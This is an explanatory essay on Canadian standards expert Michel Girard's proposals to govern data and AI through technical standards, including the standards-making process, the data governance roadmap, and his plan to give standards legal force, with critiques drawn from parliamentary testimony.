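# Michel Girard on standards as instruments of AI and data governance

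## Michel Girard and the standards system he works from

Michel Girard is a Canadian specialist in technical standards who argues that standards can govern data and artificial intelligence (AI) alongside regulations. A legislature passes laws that say what people must do and set the penalties for not doing it, and a government then makes regulations that set out how to comply. Girard's central claim is that standards can set out how to comply just as well as regulations.

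A standard, in this sense, is a document in which a committee of affected parties agrees on requirements for a product, service or system. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Girard told a House of Commons committee in 2024 that standards from accredited organizations are "as efficient as regulations" in achieving compliance (transcript on openparliament.ca). In *Toward a Model Code for Digital Safety* (2024), he makes the wider claim that codes, standards and compliance checks can achieve the same outcomes as laws, regulations and enforcement. His evidence is mostly historical. Canada has relied on standards for safe wiring, plumbing and elevators for about a century, and he thinks the same system can handle software and data.

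### From the Standards Council to the digital standards bodies

Girard came to this view after working in the standards system. He ran the Ottawa office of the Canadian Standards Association (CSA), which has written industrial standards since 1919. From 2009 to 2018 he worked at the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), where he was vice-president for strategy. The SCC, a state-owned federal Crown corporation, accredits the organizations that write standards and approves their standards as National Standards of Canada, but does not write standards itself. In *We oversee Canada’s standardization system*, the SCC says its legal mandate is to promote voluntary standardization. Girard's proposal to give standards the force of law would take the council well beyond that mandate.

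Two of his jobs at the SCC explain much of what he argued later. One was a project to find every standard that Canadian regulations mention. The legal software firm Lexum built a database that searched the text of regulations for the acronyms of standards bodies. Girard (2014), in *Incorporation by Reference of Standards in Regulations*, told a legal conference that a high proportion of the references were to old editions that the standards bodies had since replaced. He also reported that the number of Canadian standards had fallen from 3,780 in 2010 to 2,901 in 2014, while the number from the main international bodies had risen from about 27,000 to about 30,000. He feared a "hollowing out" of the expertise that Canada needed to keep its own standards current.

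In his other formative job, in trade, he managed the negotiation of the standards clauses in Canada's agreement with the European Union and in the Canadian Free Trade Agreement. Exporters dislike paying for the same test twice, and he has kept their slogan, "One standard, one test." He used it to explain the principle to federal public servants in a webcast, Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2020).

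In 2018 he moved to the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, and began working on data. In *Canada Needs Standards to Support Big Data Analytics*, Girard (2018) argued that Canada had virtually no institutional capacity to write standards for information and communication technology. That began to change the same year, when the SCC accredited the CIO Strategy Council, whose members created the Digital Governance Council and its Digital Governance Standards Institute in 2023. The institute writes standards on subjects such as AI systems, digital identity and online voting. In October 2025 the Digital Governance Council reported that it had advanced over 50 national standards and specifications in the past year.

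As of October 2024, Girard was a senior fellow at CIGI and contributed to the council and to the institute's standards work. When he told members of Parliament that Canadians were already writing standards for AI, electronic wallets and face recognition, he pointed them to the institute, so he was recommending work he takes part in. According to an earlier biography, the Wilson Center's *Michel Girard*, he also advised the Chartered Professional Accountants of Canada on data governance, and accountants stand to gain if his plans for audits of digital systems go ahead. These ties don't make him wrong, and they give him first-hand knowledge of the procedures.

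### How a Canadian standard is made

Girard (2023), in *Enhancing Compliance with Privacy Legislation through Standardization*, gives the fullest account of the procedure. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An accredited standards body posts a notice on the SCC's Central Notification System. It has to show that no international standard covers the subject, that a new standard would bring a net benefit and that at least one group of stakeholders supports it. Anyone with an interest has 15 days to object, for example because they would prefer a different body to do the work.
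2. The body sets up a technical committee, names a volunteer chair and assigns a secretary, who drafts documents and upholds the rules. The SCC requires a balance of industry, regulators, academics or other technical experts, and consumer representatives. Most committees have 16 to 32 members. The Digital Governance Standards Institute works online and has seen some grow past 100.
3. The committee writes a draft. Often a stakeholder brings a "seed document", and the members work through it section by section.
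4. The body puts the draft on its website for public review. The committee has to deal with every comment and document whether it accepted or rejected it.
5. The committee votes. Consensus here means much more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, and at least one member from each stakeholder group has to vote in favour.
6. The body submits the final text to the SCC for approval as a National Standard of Canada.
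7. The committee stays in existence. It reviews the standard every five years, or sooner if the technology changes, and then reaffirms, revises or withdraws it.

If an international standard already exists, a Canadian body can formally adopt it instead, generally without changing the text. This has become the usual route. An SCC official said in the 2020 webcast that the council had approved 435 national standards in 2019–2020, and that 65 percent of them were adopted from international standards.

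The full procedure used to take most bodies between 18 and 36 months. Girard says that Canadian bodies can now finish within a year, and that those working online on digital subjects need only months. From the 1980s, technology companies that found the established bodies too slow formed consortia, private groups that each wrote the specifications for one technology. By the estimates Girard cites, consortia produced about 60 percent of the standards in information and communication technology, including those for USB drives and HTML. Few of them sought broad public participation. Girard is therefore asking the digital sector to adopt balanced committees and public review, a procedure that much of the sector abandoned for speed.

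He also told the Canada School of Public Service audience that "standards are not neutral", because they reflect the views of whoever puts in the time. The chair and the drafters have the most influence. Companies take part partly because they hope the committee will build the standard around technology they own, which would let them reach the market first. The first edition tends to fix the main choices for good, since whole industries may have retooled to meet it by the time of the five-year review.

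The rules give limited protection against capture. A committee cannot publish a standard if every consumer representative opposes it, but one favourable vote from that group satisfies the voting rule. The committee must also record a decision on the comments it receives, but it can reject them all. Girard's answer is that regulators should join early. Where governments expect to make a standard mandatory, a small group of regulators sits on the committee and should be comfortable enough with the final text to vote for it. Their vote does not bind their governments. Each government decides afterwards whether to adopt the standard as it is, adopt it with changes or not adopt it.

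### Specifications and safety codes

Not every document in the system goes through all seven steps. A technical specification is a quicker substitute for a standard in a field where the technology or the rules are changing fast. It doesn't have to go through the full consensus process, but it needs at least a limited peer review, with public comment only if it seems warranted. The speed is attractive for AI, but fewer outsiders review the text before people start using it.

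A safety code is much larger and covers a whole sector, such as electrical installations or buildings. Its drafters intend from the start for provinces, territories or municipalities to give it the force of law. Girard describes safety codes as essentially detailed draft regulations written by committees of stakeholders. The body of the code contains the objectives and rules, and the annexes list the standards that installers and manufacturers can use to meet them. The CSA has published the Canadian Electrical Code since 1927 and updates it every three years, while most other codes are updated every five. The National Building Code dates from 1941. It began when the federal Department of Finance asked the National Research Council for a model regulation that every municipality could adopt, because each province and city had been writing its own.

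Girard also calls these documents "model codes", and his proposal for a digital one copies their two-part structure.

### One appliance, several checks

A gas water heater, for example, comes under several parts of the system at once. Before selling it in Canada, the manufacturer contracts with a certification body. That body tests a prototype, and later some samples from the production line, against the standard for the appliance. The tests show how those particular units performed. The body then gives an assurance for the product, called certification, which the buyer sees as a mark on the casing, along with the standard's number.

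Accreditation is meant to give the buyer a reason to trust the certification body. The SCC checks that the body has the people, expertise, resources and equipment for the task. Accreditation agencies from other countries audit the SCC so that a foreign regulator can accept a Canadian test result without repeating the test.

Installation is regulated separately. The contractor who fits the heater must follow the gas and plumbing codes as the province has adopted them, and inspectors who report to the province's chief inspectors or to the municipality enforce those codes on site. Field inspectors also visit shops and remove products that lack the right mark. Regulators do not retest certified products unless consumers report systematic defects. The state has in effect handed the routine technical work to private bodies and kept the power to intervene.

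The arrangement can lead to duplicate certification, which Girard illustrated in 2014 with the example of a water heater. Rules still differed in 2024–2025, when the Standards Council of Canada was working with the provinces and territories to harmonize requirements.

This kind of certification is "third-party" because the body that checks the product is independent of the company that makes it and of anyone who wants to use it. In a first-party assessment, the company checks its own product and declares that it complies, which European Union rules allow in some cases. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer. Girard's example is a chartered professional who gives an opinion on their employer's compliance. That seems to stretch the definition, since an employee is probably not much more independent than the company.

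Money also links the different roles. Standards bodies sell copies of their standards, and some, including the CSA, have subsidiaries that earn income from testing and certification. Part of the profit can fund the writing of more standards. This keeps the system going with little public money, but it also gives those organizations a commercial interest in more standards and more mandatory certification.

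Girard considers the whole system a success on safety. He writes that product defects rarely lead to accidents, injuries or deaths, but he gives no rate and no comparison with countries that do things differently. The claim is plausible, but it needs more evidence because his case for extending the system to AI relies on it.

### Large, and mostly out of sight

The figure Girard cites most often for the size of the system comes from the SCC's monitoring project, which counted 6,073 references to standards and safety codes in Canadian regulations in 2020, 1,535 of them federal and 4,538 provincial or territorial. Girard spoke of "more than 6,000 standards" before the parliamentary committee, but the project counted references, and a standard that five provinces cite presumably adds five to the total. He also writes that the number is growing, but his 2014 slides already had it at over 6,000,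 so the growth looks slow unless the SCC changed how it counts.

The total leaves out most of the standards listed in safety codes. A regulation may refer to a code once, and the annexes to that code may list hundreds of standards. Girard told the committee that Canada uses more than 10,000 standards to keep people safe when those are included. In 2020 he had guessed at tens of thousands, so the figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

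In 2018, only 38 percent of the references to standards in federal regulations were to Canadian ones. Another 41 percent were to standards from other national or regional bodies, and 21 percent were to international standards. So no balanced Canadian committee worked on many of the standards that federal regulations make binding, and Canadians had a say in them only if they took part in the work abroad. This is one reason Girard pushes so hard for Canada to send people to international committees.

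He says more than 10,000 Canadians develop and maintain standards. The SCC, by contrast, had a staff of 149 and a budget of $29.5 million in 2021.

Girard told the members of Parliament, "It's a parallel system, but it's an invisible system." He meant partly that people notice standards only when they are missing, as when a traveller needs an adapter for a foreign socket. He also complains that senior decision makers know little about the system, and that the councils in which regulators and chief inspectors set priorities for standards run on loosely worded agreements and cheap secretariats. It is hard to learn from the regulators' own websites that these councils exist, even though their advice can end up in binding rules. Access to standards has also been a problem, because they are copyrighted and users normally have to buy them. Over the past decade or so, Canadian bodies have started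 to open up access to the mandatory ones, though some can only be viewed on a website. The Digital Governance Standards Institute lets anyone download all of its standards for free.

Girard mostly treats this obscurity as a reason legislators overlook a useful tool. It is also a weakness in the tool, as he partly concedes. His 2023 paper proposes that privacy regulators set up their own advisory body. In it, he acknowledges that some people find the Canadian system opaque, and he urges the regulators to question its complexity so that the new body can work in the open.

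## Standards for sharing data, in Canada and between countries

Girard began with data because he thought a shortage of it was holding Canadian AI companies back. Training an AI system takes large amounts of data, which other organizations usually hold. In his December 2018 brief, Girard argued that most holders would refuse to share their data until there were rules on ownership, consent, storage and disposal. The largest technology companies don't face this obstacle because they collect data through their own platforms. He made a similar case in a newspaper article. According to IAPP's *Common standards could help Canada's AI sector grow*, he wanted government and industry to develop open standards for each sector.

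He also worried about who would write the rules. For decades, Canadian technology companies had adapted to standards from consortia led by American firms, and he expected the same to happen with data. To make up for Canada's lack of capacity, he proposed a national "collaborative" that would draw up a roadmap of the digital standards the country needed. In a longer paper that followed in January 2019, *Big data analytics need standards to thrive*, he called for agreement on vocabulary, measurement and ethics, and for testing and certification programs.

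### The data value chain

Girard wanted what he calls a data value chain, the sequence in which organizations collect, share and analyse data. *Standards for the Digital Economy* (Girard, 2019) divides the chain into three stages and applies them to the food industry. In 2018, a federal advisory panel had complained of transport bottlenecks across the country and saw a chance to find them with sensors on transport and handling equipment. But the data that would explain a delay are spread across many organizations, including weather services, farmers, carriers, processors and shops.

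In the first stage, each of these organizations collects its own data and prepares them for others to use. It describes the sensor and the data set, grades the quality, tags the data with any copyright, gets permission to release them and sets a price. Girard expects data engineers to do this work. He wants standards at this stage that would give everyone the same way to describe and grade data, so that an analyst can tell whether a carrier's delivery times are as reliable as a farmer's harvest records.

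The second stage connects the holders with the analysts. A new kind of organization would either pool the data in one place or leave it where it is and give approved users credentials. It would check users' identities, remove or aggregate what privacy law protects, track each transaction and enforce limits on reuse. Girard calls these organizations "data controllers", which is confusing because in European privacy law a controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The main technical choice is the application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. In 2018 there were more than 450 platforms for connecting sensors and other devices, so a processor and a carrier could easily have picked incompatible ones.

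Data scientists and AI specialists then look for the cause of the bottleneck. They might share a lab, where farmers and shippers tell them which problems are urgent and test the solutions. Alternatively, each firm might negotiate its own access to the data. Girard wants standards at this stage to ensure that algorithms comply with the law and are trustworthy. He says very little about how standards would do this, although this is the stage closest to AI.

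The example is hypothetical. Girard wrote that no data value chain yet spanned several Canadian organizations, and that uncertainty discouraged sharing even between branches of the same organization. He offered no survey of data holders to show that uncertainty is the main obstacle. A company may keep its data to itself because the data is worth more when competitors don't have it, or because sharing would bring the company no benefit.

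Later evidence partly supports this. During consultations for the Standards Council of Canada's *Canadian Data Governance Standardization Roadmap* (2021), people from the food sector said that suppliers saw no clear benefit in joining a digital supply chain. They suggested incentives or help with the costs. A standard can specify who may use a farmer's harvest data and for what, but it can't make sharing the data worthwhile for the farmer. Letting holders charge for data would partly address this, but Girard does not explain how the participants would divide the gains.

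### Connecting systems and setting duties

In 2019 Girard listed interoperability as one of nine "data governance themes", alongside privacy, ownership and cyber security. *Data Standards Task Force for Digital Cooperation* (Girard 2020) treated it separately from data governance. Interoperability standards let different systems exchange data and interpret them in the same way. They cover APIs, file descriptions and shared vocabularies. Data governance standards set out an organization's obligations to other people when it handles data. They cover whether it must ask for consent, who owns the result, where it may store the data and when it may let an algorithm make a decision.

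Canada had an interoperability failure during the pandemic. According to the Standards Council of Canada, Statistics Canada had trouble with the distribution of protective equipment because health regions used different codes for the same items. Canada could deliver equipment but could not specify exactly which type a region needed, even though no privacy or ownership issue stood in the way.

Girard's main concern about governance in 2020 was what happens inside organizations. In *Helping Organizations Master Data Governance* (Girard, 2020), he wrote that there was not yet a standard for how companies should set data policies on ethics, transparency and trust, and he proposed what one should cover.

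The difference matters for Girard's wider argument because the two kinds of standard spread differently. Companies have a reason to follow an interoperability standard even if nobody checks, because they can't connect to their partners without it. Ignoring a privacy standard doesn't affect a company's ability to connect, and it may save money. Interoperability alone can even help misuse, since it makes it easier to combine data sets that reveal more together than apart. The success of technical standards such as Wi-Fi is therefore weak evidence that voluntary governance standards would work.

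### The Canadian roadmap

In the summer of 2019 the SCC set up the Data Governance Standardization Collaborative. More than 220 people took part, from industry, governments, civil society, Indigenous organizations, universities and standards bodies. Their task was to list existing standards, find gaps and recommend how to fill them, much as Girard had proposed six months earlier. Three of the four working groups had nearly the same names as stages in his 2019 brief, such as "Data Collection, Organization, and Grading".

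Girard may have inspired the collaborative, but the evidence doesn't show that he did. The Standards Council of Canada's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Standardization Strategies and Tools* describes it as the council's response to the Digital Charter, a set of principles that the federal government published in May 2019. The council took the method from the American National Standards Institute, which had developed it over 15 years. Girard's brief came out in September, after the collaborative had started, so he could have taken the names from the collaborative, or it could have taken them from him.

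The members settled on 35 issues in January 2020 and used more than 500 keywords to search for standards. They found about 25,000 results, or roughly 12,000 after removing duplicates. They then compared the standards with the issues, counting something as a gap only if no published document covered it, and ranked the work by urgency. The Standards Council of Canada published the resulting 35 recommendations in 2021.

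| Working group | Issues | Examples of what it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of data governance | 10 | Criteria for judging the competence of data professionals; good practice for using data for a second purpose |
| Collection, organization and grading | 8 | Common ways to measure, verify and report the quality of data |
| Access, sharing and retention | 11 | Access contracts that people and machines can both read; requirements for trusted intermediaries |
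| Analytics, solutions and commercialization | 6 | A system for valuing data; ways to explain an AI system's results in human terms; methods for finding and managing bias |

In 2018, Girard had blamed a lack of standards. The search found thousands, and the SCC worried that their "sheer volume" was adding to the confusion. On accountability, for example, the members identified no definitive gap. But they found that few of the standards were relevant, and that most of those applied to a single sector, mainly health or transport. So Girard was right that a hospital and a software company would struggle to find common rules, but writing more standards might not help them.

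Some of the recommendations do little more than name a subject and ask someone to standardize it. The privacy recommendation calls for harmonized legislation across Canada, which only legislatures can pass. The collaborative's own group on health data thought that many of the issues overlapped, and it wanted a shared glossary of people's roles in handling data instead of a standard. The members who looked at certifying data professionals warned against setting fixed requirements for a job that keeps changing, or giving the public a false sense of security. That warning also applies to Girard's plan, since he had proposed a training role for the accountants' association in certifying specialists in data valuation and assurance.

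Girard treats data that stays with its holders as a missed opportunity. The most basic challenge to this view came from interviews and a survey on Indigenous data. Indigenous participants said outside bodies had long collected data about their communities, misused it and often kept it out of reach of Indigenous governments. They wanted authority over collection and use to come before sharing. Some already had their own rules, including the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP). The consultation was small, with 36 survey responses and 12 people interviewed, and few participants came from Inuit or Métis organizations. Still, their objection applies to any plan that measures success by how much data is shared.

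The SCC planned to carry out the recommendations over five years, with a dashboard from Statistics Canada to track progress. The SCC soon extended the work to AI. According to the AI Governance Tracker, the 2021 federal budget gave the SCC $8.6 million over five years, to 2025–26, for AI standardization. By January 2023 the group had become the AI and Data Governance Standardization Collaborative, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (2023) prepared a white paper for it on using standards for AI.

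Four years after the roadmap, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) was still looking for strategies to address "some of the recommendations", according to *Advancing Data Governance Through Standardization Strategies and Tools* (2025), a call for proposals that closed in October 2025. The phrase does not show how many of the 35 recommendations the SCC had already dealt with. Canadian bodies were writing digital standards by then. The Digital Governance Council's count of more than 50 in a year suggests that the lack of capacity Girard complained of in 2018 had mostly gone, but it does not show how many of those standards addressed the roadmap's recommendations.

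### A task force for like-minded countries

Canadian rules can't settle how data move between countries, and in 2020 Girard proposed an international body to do this, the Data Standards Task Force. It would develop data governance standards and the interoperability standards for data value chains. In *Standards for digital cooperation*, his longer CIGI paper of the same year, the governance standards are meant to help regulators deal with Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google. The eventual aim was a "single data zone", in which data could circulate freely among the participating countries.

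Governments would ask the task force for standards on particular issues, much as the European Commission does with European standards bodies, and then write those standards into their own regulations. Technical committees would include governments, industry, civil society and academics. The task force would also keep a registry of existing standards, because hundreds of organizations were writing them and nobody had a full list. It would have to work much faster than traditional standards bodies and update some standards continuously.

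Girard modelled the structure on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. JoAnne Yates, a historian of standards, told MIT Sloan that newer bodies of this type care more about speed than about balancing stakeholders, because balancing them can slow the work down. Girard wanted both speed and balance. That may be possible for a file format, where the participants mostly want the same thing, but it is harder for a rule on face recognition, because the companies, regulators and civil liberties groups on the committee disagree about what the rule should achieve.

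Girard pointed to the international bodies that coordinate standards for aviation, shipping and food as precedents. They show that countries can share detailed technical rules, but governments made binding treaty commitments to create them, and both regulators and industry were asking for them. Girard accepted that neither condition held for data. *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), from the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, had set out three possible arrangements for cooperation but, as he noted, had not recommended a new UN body for data standards. CSIS's *Time to Align on Digital Governance* found few global rules on digital issues and no single institution in charge of them.

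Girard proposed starting with countries that "share similar values". Two of his colleagues at CIGI, Patrick Leblond and Susan Ariel Aaronson, had suggested a similar board for Canada, the European Union, the United States and Japan, which would also monitor whether members complied. Girard thought Canada could begin through its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, with the European Union, or with the countries of the trans-Pacific partnership.

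It isn't clear that these countries were like-minded enough about data. The agreement with the United States and Mexico already required governments to let data cross borders and barred them from insisting on local storage. It gave companies much of the free movement that the single data zone was supposed to offer, without requiring them to accept common governance standards first. The European Union puts more weight on privacy. In July 2020, a month before Girard's brief, its highest court cited American surveillance in striking down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Britain's data strategy of September 2020 called for shared standards that matched its own national interests. In *Digital trade and digital technical standards*, Bergsen, Caeiro and colleagues (2022) were still discussing opportunities for closer cooperation between the United States, the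 European Union and Britain.

China was the main country that the plan left out. Girard blamed the stalemate over global standards partly on China's rivalry with the United States, because China was gaining influence over the content of standards while American participation declined. A smaller alliance doesn't need China's consent, but it still needs the Americans, whose lack of interest contributed to the stalemate by his own account. It would also encourage China to build a zone of its own. Companies that trade with both sides would then have to meet two sets of rules, contrary to Girard's principle of "One standard, one test".

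Poorer countries could lose as well. Girard defended shared data platforms partly as a way to reach the UN's development goals, yet most of the countries with the greatest stake in those goals would not be among the first members. The trans-Pacific route would have brought in a few, such as Vietnam. The others could join later, but only after the first members had made the main choices. The conclusions of a 2022 meeting of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, included closing the gap in standardization between developed and developing countries (ITU, *The 4th Global Standards Symposium 2022*, 2022), but a club of like-minded states would do little to close it.

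No government appears to have acted on the task force proposal, and international work on AI standards has continued in older institutions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) already had a joint committee on AI when Girard made his proposal. He had joined the IEC's Market Strategy Board in 2019. Both American and Chinese experts take part in the committee, which gives it a broader membership than his alliance would have had.

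In 2021 the SCC's roadmap recommended taking part in the work on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage their AI systems. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, listed on the legal site Mondaq, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. Neither standard creates a zone in which data can move freely, and adopting them doesn't commit a country to sharing data.

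## Standards with the force of law

A company that ignores a voluntary standard on privacy or bias risks very little. By 2023 Girard wanted ministers to be able to make such standards compulsory. His *Canada needs its "New Approach" to streamline digital rulemaking* (CIGI, 2023) proposes amending the Statutory Instruments Act, the federal law on how the government examines, registers and publishes regulations. A statutory instrument is a legal text, such as a regulation, made under powers granted by an Act of Parliament. Girard wanted the Act to also recognize mandatory standards, technical specifications and programs for checking compliance as statutory instruments.

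He summarized the argument for a House of Commons committee on May 27, 2024. In the transcript on openparliament.ca it runs roughly as follows:

1. Digital technologies reach the market faster than the government can write regulations to manage the harms.
2. Standards from accredited bodies can set out how to comply with a law just as well as regulations can.
3. The Statutory Instruments Act treats standards as "merely a footnote", one of several kinds of document that a regulation can refer to.
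4. Parliament should therefore create a separate track for standards. A minister could order one from the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) as soon as a new technology appeared, and it would have the force of law once it was finished.

The second step is the weak one. Girard told the committee that everyday products "are not regulated. They are standardized and they're safe." But many of those standards are compulsory because regulations name them or provinces have adopted the codes that list them, so the safety record he relies on comes from standards and regulations together. That record is decent evidence that compulsory standards can work for wiring, but it doesn't show that standards work without a regulation behind them or that they would work for software.

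The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the other steps either. If regulations are too slow, the government could also speed up how it brings standards into them.

### One requirement, two routes

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the federal government introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have required whoever was responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to reduce the risk of biased output, for example in hiring. Regulations would have set out the details.

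Under current rules, Canada's Parliament first passes the law and gives the government power to make regulations. Under the *Cabinet Directive on Regulation*, the department then consults, estimates the costs and benefits, and usually publishes a draft for comment in the *Canada Gazette*, the government's official journal. Officials then check that the law authorizes the regulation and that the regulation respects people's rights, as the *Statutory Instruments Act* (1985) requires. Cabinet or a minister makes the regulation, the government registers and publishes it, and a joint committee of the Commons and Senate can examine it afterwards. If a good standard for bias testing already exists, the regulation can name it.

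Under Girard's approach, the minister would ask the SCC for a standard on bias testing, possibly while Parliament was still debating the law. An accredited body would set up a committee to decide which groups of applicants to compare and how large a difference counts as bias. Girard expects this to take about a year, after which employers would have to comply.

Most of the time savings come from dropping the regulation that now has to come after the standard, but that is also when government lawyers and cabinet look at the text. Girard did not tell the committee who would check that a standard stayed within the law, or whether a minister could refuse one after ordering it.

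Even under Girard's track, the bias standard would need an authorizing Act, as any statutory instrument does. That could be a new AI law or an existing law broad enough to cover hiring systems. Amending the Statutory Instruments Act would speed up only the steps after such a law is in place.

### Incorporation by reference

Canada already has a faster way to use standards, which is to incorporate them by reference in regulations. This makes a standard binding without copying out its text. A static reference fixes one edition, while an "ambulatory" reference automatically includes later amendments, usually through the words "as amended from time to time".

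Girard knew the technique well. As an SCC vice-president, he went with its chief executive, John Walter, to two parliamentary hearings on bills that would give departments a general power to use ambulatory references. Walter did nearly all the talking at the hearings. Before these bills, departments had looked for that power in individual Acts.

The Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs* (2012) records the practical case for the change. Walter said that updating a reference was so onerous that departments had stopped trying, and that some regulations cited standards that no longer existed. He recalled that after several boys in Ontario died riding on the tops of elevators, the standard had to be changed and the change had to get through the regulatory process quickly. Girard raised the uncertainty about whether later editions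 applied. SCC staff counting references had to check each Act to find out, and he thought companies had to do the same. Senator Fraser doubted this, because a company presumably knows the law on the products it makes.

Fraser worried more about control. She imagined a Canadian regulation that adopts an American tire rule, and the Americans later rewriting that rule to suit a warmer climate. Canada's rule would change too, without any Canadian deciding that it should. Walter agreed that this could happen and said guidelines should prevent it. At the time, more than half of the standards in federal regulations came from outside Canada, so this wasn't a remote possibility.

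She also pointed out that automatic amendments would bypass the joint committee that scrutinizes regulations. Walter replied that legislators often lacked the expertise to understand a technical standard. That may be true, but they don't need technical expertise to ask whether a department has exceeded its powers.

Two years later the argument was about access. The House of Commons of Canada's *Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights* (2014) heard from Ian McCuaig, a lawyer who spoke for criminal defence lawyers. He cited a regulation on ozone-depleting substances that incorporated part of the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, as amended from time to time. Breaking the regulation could bring a fine in the millions or years in prison. McCuaig was concerned that people might not know when a rule had changed, though he did not object to the treaty itself. The bill required departments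 to make incorporated documents "accessible" and protected people from punishment if the documents were not, but it did not define the term.

It was therefore unclear whether a paywalled standard would count as accessible. Walter defended charging for standards, saying that "if the standards were made free, then nobody would develop them." He also described a compromise in which some eastern provinces had paid to let their residents read workplace safety standards. His prediction was too strong, since the Digital Governance Standards Institute offers its standards for free, although somebody still has to pay for the drafting.

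Parliament passed the change in June 2015. Departments can now use ambulatory references to standards from outside bodies, but generally not to documents they write themselves. The government was still consulting on references to internal documents in 2024 (Government of Canada, 2024).

The 2015 change weakens the case for a separate track, because a department that names a standard once can have later updates apply automatically, though it still has to make the first regulation. Keith Jansa, who heads the Digital Governance Council, goes further than Girard. In TheFutureEconomy.ca's *How Standards will Modernize Canadian Regulatory Policy*, he calls incorporation by reference outdated and the slow process around it a "design failure". Girard still praised ambulatory references in 2024.

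### What Europe does differently

The "New Approach" in Girard's title is a European method that dates from 1985. European laws state essential requirements in general terms, and standards bodies supply the technical detail at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists the finished "harmonized" standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity").

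| | Canada today | European Union | Girard's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the standard | Often industry or a regulator | The European Commission | A minister, through the SCC |
| What gives it legal effect | A regulation that names it | A listing in the Official Journal | Its status as a statutory instrument |
| Must companies follow it? | Yes, if the regulation requires it | No, but following it brings a presumption of conformity | Yes |

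Girard told the committee that once a European standard is out, "Industry has to comply with it." This is wrong, because harmonized standards remain voluntary, as Jansa acknowledges in his article. A company can meet the law in another way if it can prove that its method works. Most companies follow the standard anyway because the proof is expensive, so Girard's claim is closer to true in practice than in law.

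This difference matters most when a standard is poor or out of date. If researchers find a better test for bias, a European employer can adopt it at once and defend the choice. Under Girard's plan, a Canadian employer who did the same would be breaking the law until the committee updated the standard. The European design seems better for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

His other foreign examples also need correcting. The Commission requested ten AI standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, not in December as he said. In the United States, he attributed work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to White House orders. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, did give NIST work on AI, but NIST's framework for managing AI risks is voluntary, and its smart grid work came from an Act of Congress.

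Girard also said that Britain had set up a standards institute for AI and that people "have to comply" with the standards on an approved list. The AI Standards Hub, launched in 2022, catalogues standards and trains people to use them. Britain has a list of designated standards for products, but following them is voluntary and brings a presumption of conformity much like Europe's. All three places use standards heavily, but none of his examples is a system in which a minister orders a standard that binds companies as soon as it is published.

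Canada already has something close to the European model. Girard told the members that Health Canada keeps a list of recognized standards that manufacturers can use to comply with its medical device regulations. When a new hip replacement part appears, the department can add a standard to the list without amending the regulation. He called this "a great way of doing things". The government could do the same for AI once there was an AI law to attach the list to, which would be a more cautious reform than the one he was proposing.

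Europe has also had to settle the question of public access to standards, which Canada left open. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had to release several harmonized standards, mostly on toy safety, to two non-profit groups. The court treated such standards as part of EU law because of their legal effects, and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Its reasoning would apply even more strongly to the compulsory standards Girard wants, since compliance with harmonized standards is voluntary. Free access would be hardest to arrange for adopted international standards, which the international bodies normally sell.

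### The objections in committee

Members of Parliament pressed Girard on who would make the decisions. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #124 for Government Operations and Estimates*, Taylor Bachrach of the New Democratic Party raised the online harms bill then before Parliament. He said its definitions were already contentious and that Girard's approach could leave them to "an unaccountable body". He asked whether there were limits to what standards bodies should decide.

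Girard didn't name any. He replied that regulators sit on the committees and vote, and that a standard they oppose as a bloc will not advance. The government can also adapt an international standard that it finds too weak, and it has "the last word" on what it adopts. That describes the present system fairly, but it is less clear that the government would keep the last word if a standard gained the force of law on completion.

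His answer also treats regulators as a substitute for elected members. Few voters will mind how a committee measures whether a wire overheats, but how much bias is acceptable in hiring, or what counts as harmful speech, is a political choice. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made a similar criticism of the draft EU AI Act in 2021, arguing that much of its real rule-making would happen in standards bodies, where civil society had little influence. The criticism applies more strongly to Girard's plan, since European companies at least keep the right to depart from the standard.

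Bachrach then remarked that the procedure sounded "an awful lot like the process for creating regulations" and asked what the difference was. Girard cited the system's checks and balances and its speed. Bachrach still found the difference "somewhat nuanced". Speed is the better answer, but it depends on the one-year estimate being right.

He later returned to the subject to ask about capture by industry, because unions had complained that governments consult them only after companies have shaped the text. Girard answered that committees must be balanced and open, and that anyone can join the ones that write digital standards, according to openparliament.ca. Open membership helps, but it favours whoever can afford to send people to meetings for a year. When the Liberal member Jenica Atwin raised worries that incorporation by reference was undemocratic, Girard went further, saying, "There's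 no regulatory capture or industry capture" (House of Commons of Canada transcript). That is hard to reconcile with his 2020 warning that standards are not neutral, which is more convincing. Compulsory standards would also make capture more rewarding, because a company that got its own technology written into one would have customers who were legally required to use it.

Julie Vignola of the Bloc Québécois asked whether it was democratic to regulate before legislating. Girard agreed that the law has to come first. Regulators could then set standards, revise them often and measure the results, and "once the technologies mature, it makes sense to regulate them." This makes standards a temporary measure, which is easier to defend than a permanent system alongside regulation. But it doesn't fit his favourite precedent, electrical wiring, a mature technology that Canada still governs through a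 code that committees write.

Girard also told Stephanie Kusie, a Conservative, that using standards in place of regulations would reduce the burden on industry, but he gave no figures. A compulsory standard costs a company about as much to follow as a regulation with the same requirements, and more if it must also pay for certification. Savings would have to come from better drafting or from rules that match across provinces.

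### The 2028 forecast

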